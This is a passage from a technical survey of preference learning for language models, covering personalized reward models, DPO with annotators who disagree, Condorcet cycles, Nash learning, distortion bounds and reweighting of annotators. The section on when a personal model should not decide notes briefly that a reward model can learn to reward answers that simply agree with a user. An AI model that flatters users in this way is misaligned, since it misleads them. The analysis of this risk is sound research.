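Here Δ is the difference between the two answers' representations in the existing model, V contains K directions that all users share, and w_u contains the user's K weights. A language model with 7 billion parameters may represent an answer with 4,096 numbers. If K is 10, the developer has to learn 10 numbers about a new user instead of 4,096.

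The savings come from assuming that people differ in only K ways. If none of the training users cared whether an answer cites its sources, V may contain no direction for it, and the model can't represent a new user who cares a lot. For this reason, Park and colleagues assume that users' weights cover every direction, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that such diversity is necessary and sufficient for this kind of model.

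It's also risky to interpret one direction as "brevity" or "warmth". For any invertible matrix A, replacing V with VA and w_u with A⁻¹w_u leaves every prediction unchanged, so the preference labels don't determine the individual directions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tries to make such models easier to interpret by separating what users have in common from where they differ.

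Another version, described in the statistical survey, calculates the weights from information about the annotator, so it can score answers for a new user before they label anything. But it gives everyone with the same recorded background the same weights, although people in the same demographic group often disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead infers a user's preferences from a reference set of their earlier choices.

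### How many labels each person has to give

In-context adaptation needs no training for a new user. The reward model takes a few of the person's past choices as input and predicts their next one. *P-GenRM* (2026) also adapts to a person from a few choices, and was tested on Chatbot Arena-Personalized, a dataset of chatbot votes linked to individual users. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) tested in-context adaptation on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Their "new user" was a small group of participants whom they treated as one type.

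| Earlier choices given to the model | P-GenRM, chatbot answers | Food choices only | Food choices and response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | – | – |
| 2 | 64.6% | – | – |
| 3 | 72.7% | – | – |
| 4 | 72.5% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | – | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | – | 63.1% | 70.5% |

P-GenRM stopped improving after three choices, which is surprisingly few given how often people contradict themselves. The margins of error are about two points, so more choices may still have helped slightly. Pooling information across users by adding 50 "prototypes" also raised accuracy, from 72.7% to 74.3% on the same dataset and from 65.3% to 67.5% on PRISM.

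All of these figures are accuracies, not gains over a shared model, and the possible gain depends on the kind of disagreement. In each of the three populations from the beginning, 70% of labels favour y, so a shared model that always predicts y is right 70% of the time. If 70% of people always pick y and the rest never do, a perfect personal model is right every time. If everyone picks y with probability 0.7, it is right 70% of the time, the same as the shared model. It also gains nothing if half the people pick y with probability 0.9 and half with 0.5, because a personal model improves accuracy only when some people pick the other answer more often than y.

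Wavering also limits how accurate any model can be. If people pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, as the three-day retest suggests, even a perfect model of someone's tastes would predict only 80% of their labels. Compared with that limit, 72.7% is a good result, although the retest used different people and questions.

Other evidence suggests that modelling individuals or groups doesn't always improve on a shared model. Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator fits a single shared model, yet it beat several models of user groups. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that giving a reward model the user's profile helped with some underlying language models but not others, and that larger models weren't reliably better at personalisation.

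The available datasets make it hard to study how accuracy depends on the number of labels per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 1,287 PRISM participants with an average of six dialogues each, half of them for training. It also uses a dataset of Reddit summaries in which 40 people labelled about 3,750 pairs each, and limits new users there to 50 pairs for training. PRISM has too few labels per person, and the Reddit dataset too few people, to measure how accuracy would grow from 5 to 500 labels per person across a broad population.

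*PerSPL* (2026) tries to make up for missing labels by fitting a separate mapping from scores to preferences for each user, using it to label responses from a shared pool, and keeping only the high-confidence labels. The same response can get different labels for different users. These artificial labels add training data but no new information about the user, so if the first few real labels misrepresent the user's taste, the artificial ones may reinforce the mistake.

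Sun and colleagues claim that in-context adaptation to a new person is "fundamentally impossible" from binary choices alone. Their proof covers a simplified transformer that multiplies each answer's features by the person's choices, averages the results and applies a fixed linear rule. In the simplest case, with one feature that always differs by 1, the average is tanh(θ/2), where θ is the person's weight. The average is 0.46 for a person with θ = 1 and 0.96 for a person with θ = 4. A linear rule that is correct for the first person would therefore estimate the second person's weight at 2.1 instead of 4.

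The claim is too strong, because the problem comes from the linear rule. If the feature differences vary in every direction, a person's weights determine this average uniquely, and ordinary logistic regression on enough of their choices would recover those weights. Still, in a simulation, a GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 92.5% for people like those in its training data to 69.4% for people unlike them. Adding response times raised accuracy for the second group to 87.5%. Long chatbot answers would make response times harder to interpret, as they would for the method that Echenique and colleagues propose.

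### What direct training needs to know about annotators

Personal reward models can also help a developer who wants a single policy. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and colleagues ask whether DPO-style methods could train such a policy without personal reward models. The policy should maximise average utility over several types of user, each following Bradley–Terry, minus the usual KL penalty.

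The earlier proofs that anonymous labels can't achieve this covered particular models of choice, and Shirali and colleagues extend them to any continuous model. They also examined 1,519 Pew survey questions using the Borda ranking, which ordinary DPO follows. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136.

Knowing that two labels came from the same person allows an approximate correction. Let D be the average utility difference between two answers and V its variance across people. Then

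P(y ≻ y') ≈ σ(D) + ½ σ''(D) V

where σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO in effect uses only the first term. If half the population has a difference of 2 and the other half is indifferent, the true probability is 69.0%. The first term alone gives 73.1%, and both terms give 68.6%.

To estimate V, the developer trains a second model to predict the chance that one person picks particular answers in two comparisons. Applying it to the same comparison twice gives Var(q_h), the variance between people in how likely they are to pick y. Dividing by σ'(D)² converts this to a variance in utility. The training data can consist of different comparisons by the same person, but if nobody repeats a comparison, the second model has to predict a case that isn't in its training data.

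In a simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured a compromise answer, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average utility. A correction twice as strong as the theory recommends worked even better.

The approximation is inaccurate when people value an option very differently. In the earlier population, where 70% value an option at +1 and 30% at −10, D is −2.3 and V is 25.4. The formula predicts that the option wins 95% of labels, but it actually wins 51%. The correction is therefore least reliable when a minority has much more at stake, which is also when average utility and majority opinion differ most.

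Suppose the developer could instead get a label from every type on every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a simple loss then finds the best policy, given enough data, by using only the pairs on which all types agree. If Δ_u is type u's utility difference between y and y', then

P(all pick y) / P(all pick y') = exp(Σ_u Δ_u)

Each type's odds of picking y are exp(Δ_u), so multiplying the odds across types adds the exponents. The sum of the utility differences can therefore be recovered from the unanimous labels, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average.

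For example, if three equally common types have differences of +1, +1 and −4, two of the three usually prefer y, but the average difference is −0.67. When all three agree, they pick y' 88% of the time, because the two types with mild preferences sometimes pick y' and the third almost never picks y.

But all three agree only 8% of the time here, so the loss discards 92% of the data. With ten types that are all close to indifferent, they would agree about 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that depends on the answers only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model must discard every pair with disagreement to reliably find the best policy. A direct method therefore has to give up either consistency, meaning convergence to the right answer with unlimited data, or efficient use of its labels.

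They also trained Llama 3 models on HH-RLHF pairs, with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length text. Using unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the true average utility from 67.4% to 71.7%, and a reward model's from 89.6% to 93.9%. This comparison doesn't account for the extra labels needed. For each pair, the researchers drew new labels from the three types until all the labels agreed. In the three-type example above, that would take about 37 labels per pair, and real annotators would soon start repeating their earlier answers.

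The solution is to train a reward model for each type of annotator, average the scores, relabel the dataset with the averages, and then run DPO. This uses all the labels and still converges to the right policy, but only if the developer can identify the types and learn their rewards accurately. It also takes more training and storage. Developers who don't intend to personalise their models therefore still face the difficulties of mixtures and personal models.

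### When a personal model shouldn't decide

Shirali and colleagues note that a universal policy may be better when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. A personal reward model can't identify those cases from a user's choices alone. If a user regularly prefers answers that agree with them, the model learns to reward agreement. If 70% of people choose a correct answer and 30% choose a confident but wrong one, a shared model favours the correct answer for everyone, while personal models would favour the wrong answer for the 30%.

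People don't necessarily want a model to learn only from their choices. Many PRISM participants asked for truthfulness, but participants sometimes chose the answer with the most errors. A model trained only on choices would learn from those mistakes and not from the request for truthfulness.

A developer could personalise length, format and tone, and use a shared model for accuracy and safety. That would still address much of the disagreement between annotators, since length was the most common cause in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

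## Choosing one policy for people who disagree

If a developer uses a shared model for accuracy and safety, that model has to serve people who want different things. Even if the developer knew exactly what everyone preferred, with no careless labels and no missing groups, the developer would still have to choose a rule for combining those preferences, and reasonable rules can give different answers.

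### When majorities form a cycle

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. For example, suppose there are three equally large groups, and the first ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores fits these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

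A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each of the three pairs gives the answers equal scores, so the KL penalty keeps the policy at the reference model. If the reference model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, so does the trained policy. A policy that always gave C would win 62% of comparisons against it.

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, doesn't use scores. It trains a model to predict the preference probability of any pair, then looks for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

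π* = argmax_π min_π' E[p*(y ≻ y' | x)]

Here y comes from the policy π and y' from a rival policy π'. Both sides can choose from the same policies, so π* wins at least half the time on average against every rival. (In practice, a KL penalty or limit applies to both sides.)

In the cycle, π* gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gives A wins half its comparisons with A, two thirds with B and one third with C, which averages to a half. The same is true of policies that always give B or always give C, so no policy can beat π* more than half the time.

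When the majorities differ in size, the mix can look strange. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes a real cycle in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a three-way cycle, the Nash solution gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which here would be 62% for Hutchinson, 33% for Manigo and 5% for Resnick. A Borda count, which adds up each candidate's margins, would put Resnick narrowly first, at +258 against Hutchinson's +253.

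Mixing gives minorities limited protection. Liu, Long and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that, without a KL penalty, Nash learning mixes answers only if no answer beats every other by a majority. If 60% of people prefer A to everything else, the policy always gives A.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests matching preferences instead, so that if people split 60–40 between two answers, the policy gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. This also has a drawback, because a random person gets the answer they prefer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if the policy always gives the majority's choice.

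### How often human preferences form cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues assume that at least three people rank the answers to a prompt at random, with some rankings more likely than others. Under that assumption, a cycle somewhere among the answers becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But real people don't rank answers at random, and a cycle among bad answers does no harm if one good answer beats them all.

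Real elections nearly always have such a majority winner. Todd and Volić found one in 536 of 538 US elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones and all 328 Australian ones. In 22,309 online polls, usually with far fewer voters, the rate was 73.6%, though some of the remaining polls may be ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a strict majority winner in 86% of cases and one that was only tied for first in another 8%, but its collection also includes sports results and city rankings.

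The closest evidence for chatbots comes from Arena votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in its sample, but three weaker models (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy) formed a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) had found a cycle among the same three, probably in overlapping data. Models of similar strength can easily form a cycle by chance. If three models are exactly equal, chance produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of pairwise winners are cycles.

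Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether chance could explain the misfit in 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models. The test measured the share of variation in the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce. This share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated data that followed Bradley–Terry, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%. The misfit is therefore probably real, but small. A misfit can also occur without a majority cycle. In the earlier example where half the population was indifferent, no scores could fit the log-odds, but majority preferences still ranked a best and c worst.

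Xing suspects that voters pay closer attention to some comparisons than others, but acknowledges that pooling different voters and prompts could have the same effect.

Cycles in labels from language models are weaker evidence about people, because a single model judge can give inconsistent labels, whereas the cycle with A, B and C comes from people who are each consistent. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that model judges tend to produce cycles when answers are almost equally good, or when each answer is better on different criteria. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such inconsistency was strongly correlated with a measure of position effects.

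None of this shows how often people's preferences among several answers to one prompt form a cycle. To measure that, a developer would need many people to compare at least three answers to the same prompt, but many preference datasets have only two per prompt.

### Four rules that pick four answers

Even without a cycle, the majority's choice may not be the best one. Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question in four styles, and three groups value them as follows (the numbers are invented):

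| | Chatty | Detailed | Plain | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General readers (60%) | 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Specialists (20%) | 1 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Language learners (20%) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Average utility | 6.4 | **6.8** | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Worst-off group's utility | 1 | 0 | 2 | **4** |
| Largest regret | 9 | 4 | **3** | 6 |

A group's regret is how much less it values the answer it gets than its favourite answer. For the plain answer, regret is 3 for general readers, 3 for specialists and 2 for language learners, so the largest regret is 3. Chidambaram and colleagues combine their annotator types into one policy by minimising the largest regret.

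Majority rule picks the chatty answer, since 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. Nash learning and the Borda score, which a standard reward model follows, pick it too. Average utility favours the detailed answer, which is only slightly worse than the chatty one for general readers and helps specialists a lot, but is useless to language learners. Maximising the worst-off group's utility favours the simplified answer, although 80% of people like it much less than the detailed one.

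Majority rule needs to know only which answer each person prefers. The other rules compare utilities between people, and each is sensitive to different errors in that comparison:

- If language learners' utilities were all 5 points higher, the worst-off rule would switch from simplified to plain. Average utility and regret would still pick the same answers, because they depend only on differences between answers.
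- If language learners cared four times as much about every answer, average utility would switch from detailed to plain, and regret from plain to simplified.
- Regret also depends on which answers are available. Add a translation that language learners value at 10 and everyone else at 0. Their regret over the plain answer rises from 2 to 8, so the rule switches to simplified, even though it doesn't choose the translation.

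A policy that varies its answers can also do better than any single answer. Giving the plain answer 69% of the time, the detailed one 26% and the chatty one 6% would reduce the largest expected regret from 3 to about 2.6.

None of these rules is right for every question. Majority rule is reasonable for tone and format, where little is at stake. For medical or safety advice, a developer has more reason to protect the worst-off group.

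### How much average utility a method can lose

Comparisons leave out some of the information needed to maximize average utility, and Gölz and colleagues work out how much utility can be lost as a result. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest possible average utility, while a method with a distortion of 2 could achieve only half of it.

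They assume utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person prefers y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))), where u is that person's utility. Everyone has the same β, and a larger β makes choices follow utilities more reliably. They also assume unlimited labels, consider one prompt at a time, and let the policy be any mix of answers.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

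(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. RLHF can do worse, and so can DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in this setting.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning (the best possible) | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO with no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
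| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, they also prove that the distortion of RLHF is at least about β, or roughly twice that of Nash learning.

Some loss is unavoidable, as an example with β = 5 shows. Suppose 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group nearly always picks the special answer, and everyone else picks against it slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair splits 50–50 and no method can identify the special answer from these comparisons. Yet its average utility is 0.025, about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

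The proof for Nash learning replaces the curved logistic function with a straight-line bound. For utilities between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), with ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

Let u be a person's utility from the Nash policy's answer, and v their utility from the answer of the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any rival, so the left side averages at least 0. The right side must then also average at least 0, so the highest average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, which equals the bound above.

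A KL limit makes the worst case for RLHF much worse. With β = 5, suppose 97% of people value answers a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Answer a has 6.5 times the average utility of b, and 71% of people would pick it over b. But b beats c slightly more often than a does (3.6% against 3.2%), so if almost every comparison in the dataset involves c, the reward model scores b above a. If the reference model almost never gives c, the KL limit rules c out and RLHF moves towards b. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between a and b, so it favours a. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β in such cases, and that it can be unbounded if the two answers in each pair aren't sampled independently.

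These are worst cases and don't measure how much a typical policy loses. The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. An average utility of 0.1 when 0.2 was possible gives a ratio of 2, but adding 0.5 to everyone's utilities reduces it to 1.17.

A low distortion for the whole population can also hide a bad result for one group. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They then calculated distortion for overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning, but only 1.12 if everyone got a coffee at random. Nash learning gave the population a higher average rating than random assignment did, but gave several groups a lower one.

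The researchers' own method learns a policy for each group and mixes the policies of all the groups a person belongs to, which reduced the figure to 1.08. This helps only if the developer knows people's groups and is willing to give them different answers. The researchers also chose the groups partly because their tastes differed. But when two equally large groups each value only their own favourite answer at 1, any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that takes the group into account can reach 1.

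### Duplicate answers and dishonest labels

Answers sampled from one language model are often nearly the same, and these near-copies can change which answer wins. In the earlier cycle, all three answers have a Borda score of 0.5. C beats A two thirds of the time, so adding a near-copy of A gives C credit for beating it twice. C's score rises to 0.56, while A stays at 0.50 and B falls to 0.44. A standard reward model would then rank C first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Nash learning would just split A's one-third probability between the two copies.

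Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward modelling has this weakness and propose a fix. Their training loss gives less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset, so two near-copies count roughly as one. They tested it on answers to one prompt, with language models as annotators, and duplicates changed the resulting model's scores much less than the standard model's.

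The method assumes that people value similar answers about equally, so it needs a good measure of similarity. A measure based on wording might treat "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" as nearly identical, even though the difference could be dangerous.

Procaccia and colleagues add that resistance to near-duplicates makes deliberate manipulation harder. People can still lie about their preferences, though, and lying can help them under rules other than the Borda count too. If language learners in the medical example claimed to care four times as much as they do, the average-utility choice would change from the detailed answer, which they value at 0, to the plain one, which they value at 2. General readers could respond by claiming that the plain answer was worthless to them, which would make their favourite, the chatty answer, win.

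Majority rule is harder to manipulate in that example, because specialists and language learners can't overturn a 60% majority by lying. But lying can still work when no answer is most people's favourite. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under any non-random voting rule with at least three possible winners, someone can sometimes gain by lying, unless one voter always decides the result.

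Paid annotators have little reason to try this. They may never use the model, and each contributes only a small share of the labels. The risk is greater in a public vote on a chatbot's behaviour, or on a leaderboard where a company gains if its model ranks higher.

### The case for standard RLHF

Standard RLHF breaks many rules of good voting yet works well, and Xiao and colleagues argue that the way developers collect labels explains much of this. Suppose a dataset compares every pair of answers to a prompt, with exactly one label per pair. An answer's Borda score is then the share of its comparisons that it won. If one answer won all its comparisons, it gets the highest score, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces that ranking. With data collected this way, RLHF meets two majority-based criteria that it fails in general.

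But the "majority" on each pair is then a single person. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer the bold answer to each of two others. If different people label the two pairs, the bold answer wins both only 36% of the time, and with nine rivals it would win every comparison 1% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that the reward model reflects its labels, which may misrepresent the population. In practice, a reward model also learns from similar prompts, so its scores average over many people and the usual problems of averaging return.

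For datasets with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority label. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majorities they win, which puts the bold answer first instead of the safe one. The drawback, as with the sign estimator, is that the size of each majority no longer affects the ranking.

Another, simpler defence of scores is that cycles will rarely matter if majority winners are as common among chatbot answers as in elections. Xing estimates that, after allowing for noise, the best Bradley–Terry fit to Arena votes loses only 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, where a fair coin flip carries 1 bit. Scores are also easier to use, since a developer can rate a new answer without comparing it to another. A developer with limited resources would probably gain more from better labels than from switching to Nash learning. The case for switching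 is stronger when the reference model's answers differ greatly from those in the preference data, because RLHF's guarantees are worst there.

### Whose preferences should count

Every rule so far assumes a fixed population, but someone has to choose who is in it. If a developer counts the chatbot's current users, people who gave up on it because it served them badly have no say. Counting conversations instead of people gives heavy users more influence. And some answers affect people who never use the chatbot, such as the patients of a doctor who does.

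International surveys raise the same problem. Giving equal weight to each of the five countries in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues would give one Italian about 25 times the influence of one Indian. Weighting by population would let India outvote the other four countries combined. Statistics can't settle which weighting is fairer. For a question of fact, a developer may reasonably rely on experts instead of using either one.

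Once the developer has chosen a target population, reweighting can bring the labels closer to it. Each label from group g gets the weight

w_g = (g's share of the target population) / (g's share of the labels)

and training multiplies that label's loss by w_g. Suppose 80% of labels come from people under 35, but only half of the target population is that young. Labels from younger people then get a weight of 0.625, and labels from older people 2.5. If 80% of the younger annotators and 30% of the older ones prefer answer A, its share falls from 70% in the raw labels to 55% after reweighting.

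Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. Here, 10,000 labels from different people would be only as informative as 6,400 equally weighted ones. Weighting by country, age and education at once would reduce that number further, and weighting can't represent a group that provided no labels. The developer also needs to know who gave each label, which rules out datasets like HH-RLHF.

Reweighting also assumes that annotators resemble the other people in their group. If only 10% of older people in the target population prefer A, compared with 30% of the older annotators, the true share is 45% and the reweighted estimate of 55% wrongly shows a majority for A. This could easily happen, since people in the same demographic group often disagree and those who do paid labelling online may be unusual for their age. A developer can check by asking a small random sample of the target population to label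 some of the same pairs.
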